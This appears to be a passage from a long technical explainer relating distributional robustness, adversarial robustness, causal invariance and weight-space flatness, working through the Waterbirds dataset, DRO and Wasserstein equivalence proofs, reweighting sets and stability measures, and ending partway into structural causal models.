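# How distributional robustness, adversarial robustness and causal invariance are related in machine learning

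## What the four properties measure

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps performing when conditions differ from those of its training. Researchers measure it in several ways. Distributional robustness concerns changes in the make-up of the data a model receives. Adversarial robustness concerns small changes to a single input, of the kind an attacker might choose to cause an error. Causal invariance concerns rules that hold in every setting where people collect data. Flatness, which often appears alongside these three, concerns small changes to the model's numerical weights. The four ideas came from different fields, and each has its own mathematics and training method.

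### The bird classifier

The Waterbirds dataset can illustrate all four properties. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* for a deliberately simple task, telling waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs labelled with each bird's species and outline, then pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and all other species are landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

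A learning algorithm can use both core and spurious features to classify the bird. The bird's shape and plumage are core features because they determine the label. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in some data but does not determine it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) formalize this distinction in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Given the core features, the label is statistically independent of the spurious ones, so the background adds no information about the bird's class once its shape and plumage are known. The distinction is clear in Waterbirds because the researchers added the backgrounds themselves. It is much harder to draw in advance for chest X-rays, where models have relied on marks specific to one hospital.

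A loss function ℓ scores the model's output f(x) for a picture x against the true label y, and is small when the model gives the right label a high probability. The risk of a model is its average loss on data from a stated distribution, written E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. Nobody can compute that average over every picture the distribution might produce, so ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training set instead.

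ERM works well as long as later data come from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise there is a distribution shift, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and in testing. For example, a rule that predicts the label from the background alone, ignoring the bird, gets 95% of the training pictures right. But Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in their test set, so the same rule would get only about half of those pictures right.

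### Worst-group risk

Label and background together split the pictures into four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group risk is the highest risk among them:

max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g]

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network of that time, on Waterbirds. It classified every training picture correctly and reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test pictures, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average remained high because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so even a 40% error rate among them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. The perfect training score also shows that worst-group risk indicates reliability only when measured on pictures not used in training.

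In this definition, only the proportions of the groups change. In a region where most waterbirds stand in forests, for example, the data are a different mixture of the same four groups. The risk on any mixture is a weighted average of the four group risks, so it is highest when the data come entirely from the worst group. A low worst-group risk therefore guarantees a low risk on every mixture, and the definition needs no limit on how far the proportions move from those in training. The guarantee assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. It does not cover waterbirds on snow, because none of the groups contains snow, or waterbirds on land photographed with a blurrier camera, because the blur changes the distribution within a group.

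The idea of preparing for the worst distribution comes from operations research, with further roots in statistics and control theory. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) recounts how Scarf worked out which distribution with that mean and variance makes the vendor's costs highest, then chose the order that keeps those highest costs as low as possible. Delage and Ye later named the approach distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

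The uncertainty set is the collection of distributions against which one wants protection. A weakness of Scarf's set is that very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes how later researchers turned to neighbourhoods, which contain all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data. One such distance is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum transport cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its mass. Here the radius of the neighbourhood gives the size of the change as a number.

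Sagawa and colleagues preferred named groups because a wide neighbourhood can contain implausible distributions, and guarding against those makes a model too pessimistic. Their training method, group DRO, minimises the highest training risk among the groups. It requires somebody to decide which groups matter and record the group of every training picture.

### The minimal adversarial perturbation

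Now leave the mixture alone and alter one picture. The minimal adversarial perturbation of a picture x is the smallest change r that alters the model's prediction:

min ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

A computer stores a picture as a long list of pixel values, say between 0 and 1. The change r adds or subtracts a little at each pixel, and the result must stay within that range. The norm ‖r‖ gives the size of the change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, while another common norm records only the largest change to any one pixel. The choice of norm matters because a faint tint over the whole picture can be large by the Euclidean norm and tiny by the other, while the reverse can be true of a single bright dot. For a mallard that the model labels correctly, the measure is the size of the smallest r that changes the prediction to "landbird". The prediction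 must stay the same for all smaller changes, so a larger value means a more robust model.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this distance can be so short that people cannot see the difference, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Their original problem was to find the smallest r that produces one particular wrong label, the target. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give the version without a target, where any wrong label counts. The two problems are the same for a classifier with two labels, like the bird classifier, because there is only one wrong label.

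The direction of the change matters far more than its size. One of the networks Szegedy and colleagues examined had a test error of 1.64% on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, whereas random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Adding random noise to the mallard image therefore reveals little about its minimal perturbation. The true minimum is hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers use an optimiser to search for a short r. The length of the r it finds is an upper limit on the minimum, because a better search may find a shorter one.

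The formula compares f(x + r) with f(x) and does not include the true label. A classifier that labels every picture "landbird" therefore has no adversarial perturbation of any size, even though it is useless. Researchers also assume, outside the formula, that the perturbation does not change the bird's true label. This assumption is safe for perturbations too small to see, but it fails when the budget is large enough to turn a picture of a mallard into one of a sparrow. In that case, a model is right to change its answer.

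Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to generate adversarial examples and used it for adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs changed, within a fixed budget, to raise the loss as much as possible. The problem has persisted in later networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the 2013 observation.

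### Invariance across environments

Invariance makes sense only with more than one source of data. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a photo source, in which people collect data under one distribution. Let Y be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let Φ(x) stand for the features that a model extracts from a picture. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, require that

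E[Y | Φ(x) = h, environment e] is the same for every environment e

for each feature value h that the environments share. Take two photo sources, each with as many waterbirds as landbirds. In one of them 95% of the birds stand on the matching background, in the other 80%. A water background then indicates a waterbird with probability 0.95 in the one source and 0.80 in the other, so the background fails the test. The bird's shape passes it. A pelican's bill means a waterbird in both.

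Causal invariance concerns changes to the process that generates the data. In causal theory, an intervention is an outside change to how one variable is generated, such as pasting different backgrounds into the photos. Interventions have no common unit of size, so one specifies which variables they may affect and often allows them to be arbitrarily strong. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) allows an environment to change the distribution of the features, but not to act directly on the label or alter the mechanism that connects features and label. A photo source whose volunteers mislabel half of the gulls breaks these conditions, and if the collection includes that source, even the bird's shape has no invariant relation to the label.

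Invariance can refer to several conditions, and *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) separates three: the same conditional distribution of the label in every environment, the same conditional mean, and the same risk. With only two labels, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the first two conditions are equivalent in the bird example. Risk can differ even when both hold. Suppose a distant silhouette belongs to a waterbird half of the time in both sources, but one source contains many more silhouettes. The risk is higher there, even though the relation between features and label is the same.

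Whether a feature passes also depends on the available environments. The Waterbirds training set comes as a single environment. If a second source also had a 95% match between bird type and background, the background would look as reliable as the bill. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling and shuffling the sources causes a similar problem, because it removes the record of what varied between them. Their training method, invariant risk minimisation, is designed to find features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the method to text and states that it succeeds only if spurious correlations vary across the training environments, so its experiments deliberately vary their strength.

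The idea is much older than these methods. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formally stating that if a model uses only the direct causes of its target, interventions on the other variables do not change its rule. Haavelmo published this in 1943, and such a model is now called a causal predictor. According to Bühlmann, nobody tried to infer causes from observed invariance until Peters and colleagues did so in 2016.

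The theory fits images less well than it fits economic variables. Arjovsky and colleagues find it awkward to assume a causal graph among pixels. Even whether a bill causes the label "waterbird" depends on what the label records. If it records the species, the species causes the bill, and if it records what an annotator saw, the bill is a cause of the label. Core features and direct causes are closely related, but the terms are not interchangeable.

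### Sharpness

Sharpness leaves the pictures, the groups and the environments as they are and disturbs the model. A neural network's weights, often millions of numbers, determine all its answers. Let w be the weights after training and L(w) the average loss on the training set. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measure sharpness as

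max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

Sharpness is the largest rise in training loss that any change to the weights of length at most ρ can produce. For the bird classifier, one would shift all the weights at once in the worst direction and record how much the loss rises on the same 4,795 pictures. The loss should stay the same, and at a flat minimum it nearly does. Because the formula subtracts the loss at the starting weights, a model with similarly high loss at all nearby weights can also count as flat. The corresponding training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), minimises the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights.

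Flatness was introduced to explain generalisation, which here means accuracy on new data from the same distribution. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because many of its weights can be specified roughly, whereas a sharp minimum requires precise weights. A network with a shorter description is simpler, and simpler networks should overfit less. Their later article *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. This argument does not involve distribution shift, attackers or causes, so it gives no reason to expect flatness to help with them.

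*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2016) revived the idea for modern networks. It measured sharpness in a box around the trained weights that is wider for larger weights. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training on small batches of examples gave a sharpness score of about 9 and a test accuracy of 89.2%, while training on large batches gave about 925 and 87.3%. A hundredfold difference in sharpness went with a two-point difference in accuracy, which is a reason to treat the score as a ranking at most. The loss around the sharp minima also rose steeply in only a small share of directions, so random changes to the weights would mostly miss the rise, much as random noise misses adversarial examples.

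A harder problem is that sharpness depends on the scale of the weights. Many networks use rectifier units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In such a network, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next layer by ten leaves every prediction the same. A ball of radius ρ is then much larger relative to the shrunken weights, so the sharpness changes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* uses symmetries of this kind to construct equivalent models with arbitrarily sharper minima. Sharpness is the only one of the four measures that can change while every prediction stays the same. The rescaled bird classifier would have the same worst-group risk and the same minimal perturbation for every picture, and its features would pass or fail the invariance test as they did before.

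### One property or four?

Each definition specifies a set of changes and something that should survive them, and three of the definitions are explicitly based on the worst change in the set. Yu and colleagues list distributional robustness, invariance and flatness, together with a property they call stability, as inherent properties that may underlie good performance under distribution shift. But the definitions give different kinds of result: worst-group risk is a loss, the minimal perturbation is a distance, invariance is an equation that holds or fails, and sharpness is a rise in loss whose scale depends on how the network is parameterized.

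The rule that reads the label off the background could score very differently on these measures. It misclassifies every waterbird on land, so its worst-group risk is as high as possible, and it fails the invariance test as soon as two sources differ in their backgrounds. Yet it might be quite hard to fool with small changes to a picture, if it averages colour over the whole scene and turning a lake into a forest takes a large change to many pixels. Moayeri and colleagues indeed found that adversarially trained classifiers relied on backgrounds more than classifiers with standard training did. Does success on one of these measures ever imply success on another, and if so, under what conditions? Do all four follow from a single definition of reliability, or are their formulas merely similar?

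## Proofs linking adversarial attacks to shifts of the whole distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and adversarial training have exactly the same objective for one choice of uncertainty set, even though adversarial robustness concerns one input at a time and distributional robustness concerns a whole dataset. The proof is short, but the result depends on the choice of set, because other common uncertainty sets don't cover adversarial attacks.

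### Adversarial training as a case of DRO

Let P be the distribution of the data and U an uncertainty set. DRO looks for the model f that solves

min over f of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)] ]

where E_Q is the average over data drawn from Q. Adversarial training with radius ε solves

min over f of E_P[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

DRO takes its maximum outside the average, over distributions. Adversarial training takes it inside the average, separately for each picture.

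The infinity-Wasserstein distance connects adversarial attacks to shifts of the whole distribution. A transport plan turns one distribution, P, into another, Q, by specifying where each bit of probability mass goes. The infinity-Wasserstein distance depends on the longest move in the plan, not the average, so Q lies within distance ε of P if some plan produces Q without moving any mass further than ε. To keep labels fixed, *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) defines the distance between two labelled images as the distance between the images if their labels match, and as infinity if they differ. A plan may then change the pixels of a mallard photo but not relabel it "landbird".

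For any model, we can compare the average loss under attack (the adversarial risk) with the highest risk over this set of distributions (the worst-case risk).

The adversarial risk is never higher than the worst-case risk over the set of distributions. Moving each picture x to the point x′ within ε that has the highest loss gives a new distribution. This distribution is in the set because no picture has moved further than ε and no label has changed. Its risk equals the adversarial risk, and the worst-case risk is at least as high as the risk on any distribution in the set.

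The worst-case risk also cannot be larger than the adversarial risk. Any Q in the set has a transport plan that moves nothing further than ε. Each point that the plan moves to x′ comes from some x within ε of x′ and keeps its label, so its loss is at most the highest loss within ε of x. Averaging over the plan shows that the risk on Q is at most the adversarial risk. This holds for every Q in the set, so the two risks are equal for every model, and a model that minimises one also minimises the other.

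The step "pick the point with the highest loss" works without difficulty for a finite training set and a continuous loss. For a continuous distribution, the infinitely many choices must together form a measurable function, or the altered pictures have no well-defined distribution. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves the equivalence for error rates by constructing a measurable map that attains the worst case, and Weigand and colleagues obtain it by exchanging the order of the average and the maximum. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, credit the observation of this equivalence to work by Staib and Jegelka in 2017.

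So adversarial training protects only against distribution shifts in which every picture changes a little. Because labels are fixed, every distribution in the set has the same share of waterbirds as the training data. The backgrounds hardly change either. A common budget for attacks on images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps at each pixel, and replacing an ocean with a forest alters most pixels by much more than that. A shift from 95% matching backgrounds to 50% is therefore far outside the set, so the equivalence gives no guarantee about it. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, likewise write that training against bounded changes to each input gives no protection against global distribution shifts.

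### Budgets that apply on average

The more usual Wasserstein distances limit the average move instead of the longest one:

W_p(P, Q) = min over plans of (E[‖x′ − x‖^p])^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the mean distance moved, and with p = 2 it is the root mean square. The mean is never more than the root mean square, which is never more than the longest move, so at a given radius the set for p = 1 contains the set for p = 2, which contains the infinity-Wasserstein set. The larger sets give the attacker more options. The attacker can move pictures close to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, a short distance, and move those further from it by more than the radius.

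Suppose a classifier correctly labels four equally likely points that lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 from the boundary. A point that reaches the boundary counts as an error. Under a pointwise budget of 0.2, only the nearest point can reach it, so the error rate is at most 25%.

Now let the budget for the mean distance be 0.2. Each point carries a quarter of the mass, so moving the nearest one uses 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of the budget, and moving the next uses 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The remaining 0.1 is less than the 0.225 needed to move the whole third point, but it is enough to move a mass of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The error rate is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.111, or about 61%. If the attacker may not split a point, it stays at 50%. Splitting makes sense when each point stands for many similar pictures and the attacker moves some of them.

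Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that this greedy order is optimal in general. The attacker faces a fractional knapsack problem, in which every unit of mass is worth the same and costs its distance to the boundary, so the cheapest mass goes first. Their dual formula provides a check. For any t > 0, the error rate under a mean budget ε is at most

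εt + E[max(0, 1 − t·d)]

where d is a point's distance to the boundary. With t = 1/0.9 the first term is 0.222, and the second is (0.889 + 0.667 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.389. They add up to 0.611, so no plan can do better than the greedy one. A root-mean-square budget of 0.2 gives an answer in between. The same procedure with squared distances, and a budget of 0.04, pays for the two nearest points and 1.9% of the total mass from the third, for an error rate of about 52%.

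The kind of budget can also affect which classifier training selects. With a pointwise budget of 0.01, the classifier in the example makes no errors under attack, but neither does any other that keeps all four points on the correct side of its boundary and more than 0.01 from it, so they all have the same objective value. With a mean budget of 0.01, an attacker can push 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the mass over the example classifier's boundary, but only 5% over the boundary of a classifier whose nearest point is twice as far away. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for finite data and a small enough mean budget, DRO selects the classifier with the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors on the original data.

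However, a mean budget has the drawback that it does not limit how far any one picture may move. Kuhn and colleagues show that for convex losses with bounded slope, on data without a bounded range, the worst case for p = 1 moves an ever smaller share of the mass an ever greater distance. Pixel values have a bounded range, which rules out this extreme, but part of the third point above still moves 0.9 under a budget of 0.2. The label stays fixed in the mathematics, even if a change of that size turns the bird into one of the other class.

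Many methods replace the budget with a price. The attacker may choose any distribution but pays λ for each unit of squared distance. As Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues explain, the problem then separates into one problem for each training picture:

E_P[ max over x′ of ℓ(f(x′), y) − λ‖x′ − x‖² ]

This resembles adversarial training, but with a common penalty λ per unit of transport cost instead of a common radius. The attacker again moves points most where doing so raises the loss most per unit of transport cost. The maximum is hard to find for a neural network. A high enough λ makes the problem easy, but it also penalizes movement so heavily that the objective approaches ERM. At lower values of λ, programs usually start at each image and increase the loss in small steps. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that this can use more transport than necessary once the data have two dimensions.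 Two points may end up at destinations that they could swap to produce the same distribution at a lower transport cost, so the plan is not optimal. The link between attacks and DRO is exact for an attacker that finds the true maximum, but adversarial training in practice uses a weaker attacker.

For small budgets, Bai and colleagues avoid the search for the worst distribution. They show that if the slope of the loss is bounded, then for p > 1 and a small budget δ,

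worst-case risk ≈ ordinary risk + δ · (E[‖∇ℓ‖_*^q])^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Together, ‖∇ℓ‖_* measures how steeply the loss can rise when the pixels change. For the infinity-Wasserstein set, q is 1 and the formula uses the mean steepness. For p = 2 it uses the root mean square. If two pictures have steepness 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the root mean square is 2.24. A pointwise attack moves both pictures by δ, whereas an attack with a root-mean-square budget moves the first by 0.45δ and the second by 1.34δ. When the norm is the largest change to any pixel, the pointwise attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

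Bai and colleagues then used pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set to attack networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that withstand pointwise attacks well. Under a strong pointwise attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66%. It was 45.46% when the same limit applied instead to the root mean square, over all pictures, of each picture's largest pixel change. With a limit of 1/2 on the Euclidean size of the change, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%. These networks thus lose another 12 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker can change some pictures more than others.

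The result depended on the loss that the attack maximised. A standard loss, based on the gaps between the network's scores for different classes, left accuracy at 79.00% in the 8/255 case, well above the pointwise figure, although the attacker had more freedom. The drop appeared only after the researchers changed this loss so that the attack used none of its allowed perturbation on pictures the network already got wrong. As with the minimal adversarial perturbation, a measurement of accuracy under attack gives only an upper limit on the true value, so a poor attack can make a network look robust. The approximation also has limits, because the fast lower bound on accuracy that Bai and colleagues derived from it exceeded the measured accuracy of some networks at 8/255.

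Robustness to a Wasserstein set around the training data also guarantees good performance on new pictures from the same source, if the set is wide enough to contain the true distribution. The general result that Bai and colleagues use bounds the expected distance between the training data and the true distribution by a constant times N^(−1/n), for N training pictures of n numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers, this factor is 0.996, compared with 1 for a single training picture. The guarantee is correct but almost useless for images, though Bai and colleagues cite work that avoids the dependence on n under further assumptions.

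### Sets that reweight the data

Another family of uncertainty sets leaves every point in place and changes only how often it occurs. An f-divergence measures the size of such a change:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(r)], where r = q/p

The ratio r is the weight that Q gives to a point relative to P, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The best-known case is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with φ(r) = r log r. The KL divergence is infinite if Q gives any mass to points that have none under P.

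In the four-point example, the highest error rate under reweighting is 0% for any budget, because the classifier gets all four points right and therefore every weighted mixture of them. The points' distances d to the boundary, which determined the result for the Wasserstein sets, don't affect the error rate here. They may still affect a graded loss. With the loss log(1 + e^(−d)), the average over the four points is 0.44, and putting all the weight on the point nearest the boundary raises it to 0.64.

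Some f-divergences allow probability mass to move off the data points. Kuhn and colleagues note that the divergence then depends on how much mass leaves but not on where it goes, so the worst-case distribution puts that mass at the point with the highest loss. Total variation, which measures the share of mass that moves, is one such divergence. With a limit of 0.2, the worst-case distribution would have 20% of the mass on the wrong side of the boundary, even if all four points were a thousand times further from it.

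Reweighting sets and Wasserstein sets each contain distributions that the other lacks. Reweighting can turn a dataset with few waterbirds into one with many, which no Wasserstein set with fixed labels allows. Wasserstein sets include slightly altered pictures, which reweighting the originals cannot produce. A proof of robustness for one kind of set therefore does not carry over to the other, even though both kinds of proof are described as being about distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

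Reweighting single examples has a further weakness in classification. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that it often yields the same classifier as ERM. The argument is simplest for error rates. Each example is either right or wrong, so the attacker can gain only by shifting weight from the right ones to the wrong ones. Because φ is convex, treating all the wrong examples alike uses the least budget. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a KL budget of 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 5% becomes about 38%, and one of 10% becomes about 50%. As long as the worst-case error rate stays below 100%, a classifier with a lower ordinary error rate also has a lower worst-case error rate.

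In practice, training minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that the result still holds for common losses and a differentiable φ if the learner knows the true distribution and may use any function. Some solution of the DRO problem then makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a limited model, the theorem is weaker. For models with a single numerical output, a stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on badly misclassified examples. The classifier can therefore differ from the one ERM gives with the original loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss mostly makes training more sensitive to outliers.

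Their remedy is to reweight whole groups instead of single examples. A group usually contains both right and wrong examples, and the attacker must now raise or lower their weights together, so the argument above fails. For one f-divergence and a small budget δ they obtain

worst-case risk = ordinary risk + √δ · (standard deviation of the group risks)

The second term penalises a classifier that does well on some groups and badly on others. Hu and colleagues tested group reweighting with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups and a KL budget of 0.5. On the "adult" dataset, the worst-case error rate was 30.4% under both ERM and the reweighting of single examples. Reweighting groups lowered it to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% under ERM to 18.7%. The method did not help on "satimage", where its worst-case error was 39.6%, against 39.5% for ERM.

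Group DRO is the version without a budget. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the named groups, and its objective is

min over f of [ max over q of Σ_g q_g · E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g] ]

where the group weights q_g are non-negative and add up to one. Since the worst mixture consists of a single group, one could train on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but that group may change from step to step. Sagawa and colleagues instead adjust the weights gradually while the network learns. Each step has three parts:

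1. Draw examples from one group and compute their loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Change the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on these examples, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, three have a loss of 0.1, the fourth has a loss of 0.9, and η is 0.5. After one turn each, the fourth group has 33% of the weight, and after ten turns each at the same losses it would have 95%. In training, its loss falls as its weight grows, until another group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the procedure converges for convex problems, which do not include training neural networks.

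This algorithm controls the loss only on the training examples. A network that fits all of them perfectly minimises both the group DRO and ERM objectives. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO therefore did no better than ERM on the worst group until Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting the training data perfectly. They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because small groups tend to lose more accuracy on new pictures. The added term is 0.13C for the 56 waterbirds on land and would be 0.017C for a group of 3,500.

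### The smallest shift that makes risk unacceptable

DRO fixes the size of the shift and finds the highest risk it can cause. Finding the minimal adversarial perturbation reverses this problem by fixing the outcome, a changed prediction, and minimizing the change needed to produce it. The same reversal for whole distributions, which fixes the risk and minimizes the shift, leads to the property that Yu and colleagues call stability.

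Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that the reversed question is easier to use. A hospital can say what error rate it would tolerate, but hardly anyone can say what KL divergence to expect next year. If R is the cost of a case, such as the model's loss on it, and y is the highest acceptable average cost, they define stability as

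I(y) = min over Q of D_KL(Q‖P) such that E_Q[R] ≥ y

A larger value means a more stable model. The search over all distributions reduces to a search for one number:

I(y) = max over λ of [ λy − log E_P[e^(λR)] ]

The smallest harmful shift multiplies the probability of each case by e^(λR), with the best λ, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. High-loss cases become more common, and cases that were impossible before remain impossible.

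Take a classifier with a 5% error rate and a limit of 10%. Its stability is 0.1 · log(0.10/0.05) + 0.9 · log(0.90/0.95) = 0.021. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, it is 0.144. If R only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, stability again depends only on the ordinary error rate, so ranking classifiers by stability is the same as ranking them by accuracy. This is the counterpart of the theorem of Hu and colleagues. The measure is more informative when R is graded. Namkoong and colleagues suggest using the expected error given the variables that may change over time or between places. Their motivating example is two models that predict who uses healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on data from 2015, the year of their training data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in the following years.

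High limits are also harder to assess from data because the answer then depends on rare cases with very large losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain limit, every estimator's error shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√n as the sample size n grows.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, developed a similar measure for statistical findings. They ask how small a shift could reduce a quantity, such as the slope of a regression line, to zero:

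s = max over P of exp(−D_KL(P‖P₀)) such that the quantity is zero under P

P₀ is the distribution behind the data. The value of s runs from 0 to 1, and high values are bad because they mean that a tiny shift could overturn the finding. When the quantity is the average of R − y and the model currently meets its limit, s equals e^(−I(y)). The two classifiers above would score 0.98 and 0.87. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values over 0.6 as a sign of instability, but they base this threshold on their experience and say it should depend on the shifts one expects.

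Anscombe's quartet illustrates the s-value. Its four small datasets give the same regression slope (0.5) and p-value (0.00217) but look completely different when plotted. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. A directional version of the s-value lets the distribution of only one chosen variable shift and keeps the distribution of everything else, given that variable, fixed. If only the explanatory variable may shift, the first dataset's s-value falls from 0.465 to 0. This means no such shift could remove the slope, though a change in how the two variables are related could.

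Like the minimal adversarial perturbation, these measures give the size of the smallest change that crosses a threshold, but they give one number per dataset rather than one per picture. They also depend on the true labels, through the loss, whereas the minimal perturbation depends only on the model's predictions. The largest difference is that they reweight the data points without moving them. In the four-point example, no reweighting produces an error, so I(y) is infinite for any positive error limit and the classifier is perfectly stable by this measure, even though the minimal perturbation of the point nearest its decision boundary is 0.1.

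With a Wasserstein distance in place of the KL divergence, the connection becomes exact. A result of Ho-Nguyen and Wright implies that the smallest mean movement that raises the error rate to a share ρ of the data is

ρ × (the average distance to misclassification among the nearest share ρ)

For a correctly classified point, this distance is its minimal adversarial perturbation. Raising the error rate to 50% in the example requires a shift of 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1. The stability of the whole distribution is thus an average of minimal perturbations over the most vulnerable part of the data. For the infinity-Wasserstein distance, the required shift is the largest perturbation in that part, 0.3.

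Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure stability against an attacker who can both move data points and raise their weights. Moving a point incurs a penalty of θ₁ per unit of squared distance, and raising its weight incurs a penalty set by θ₂. Stability is the smallest total penalty needed to raise the risk to a given level. For error rates, the formula contains the squared minimal perturbation of each point. Setting θ₂ to infinity allows only movement, while setting θ₁ to infinity allows only reweighting and recovers the measures of Namkoong and colleagues and of Gupta and Rothenhäusler.

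The formula covers both kinds of shift, but the user has to choose their relative weights because the mathematics does not fix them. Suppose that classifier A has a 1% error rate and all its correct points lie 0.01 from the boundary, while classifier B has a 5% error rate and its correct points lie at a distance of 1. The limit is again 10%. If only reweighting is possible, A is more stable, at 0.144 against 0.021. If only movement is possible, with a weight of 1 on squared distance, A needs 0.09 × 0.01² = 0.000009 and B needs 0.05 × 1² = 0.05, so B is more stable by a factor of more than five thousand. Which classifier is more reliable therefore depends on how much pixel change is treated as equivalent to one unit of KL divergence.

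## Proofs linking causal invariance to worst-case risk

An uncertainty set defined by a distance contains every distribution close to the training data, regardless of what process might have produced it. An uncertainty set can also be defined as every distribution that a given class of interventions on the data-generating process would produce. For some classes of interventions, the causal predictor is exactly the one with the lowest worst-case risk over this set, so causal invariance is a special case of distributional robustness. When the interventions are weaker, a robust predictor could be more accurate than the causal predictor.

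### Structural causal models

A structural causal model computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. A small example has three variables:

X1 := N1,  Y := X1 + N2,  X2 := Y + N3

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. N1 and N2 have variance 1, and N3 has variance s. The task is to predict Y from its cause X1 and its effect X2. The loss is the squared error, so the risk is the mean squared error.

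The symbol := marks a one-way assignment. An intervention replaces the assignment of one variable and leaves the other assignments unchanged. Setting X1 to 5 raises the average of Y from 0 to 5, but setting X2 to 5 does not change Y, even though X2 correlates with Y more strongly than X1 does when s is small. Milder interventions only shift a variable or change its noise, for example by raising s from 0.25 to 4.

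Waterbirds has a similar structure. Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the bird's label, so the background is an effect of the label, just as X2 is an effect of Y. Raising s is like lowering the share of matching backgrounds.

### From causes to invariance and back

Haavelmo's result follows from the structural model. The assignment of Y and its noise determine how Y depends on its direct causes, so intervening on other variables cannot change that relation. Bühlmann requires the noise to be independent of the direct causes and to have the same distribution in every environment. In the example, Y given X1 is normal with mean X1 and variance 1 for every value of s.

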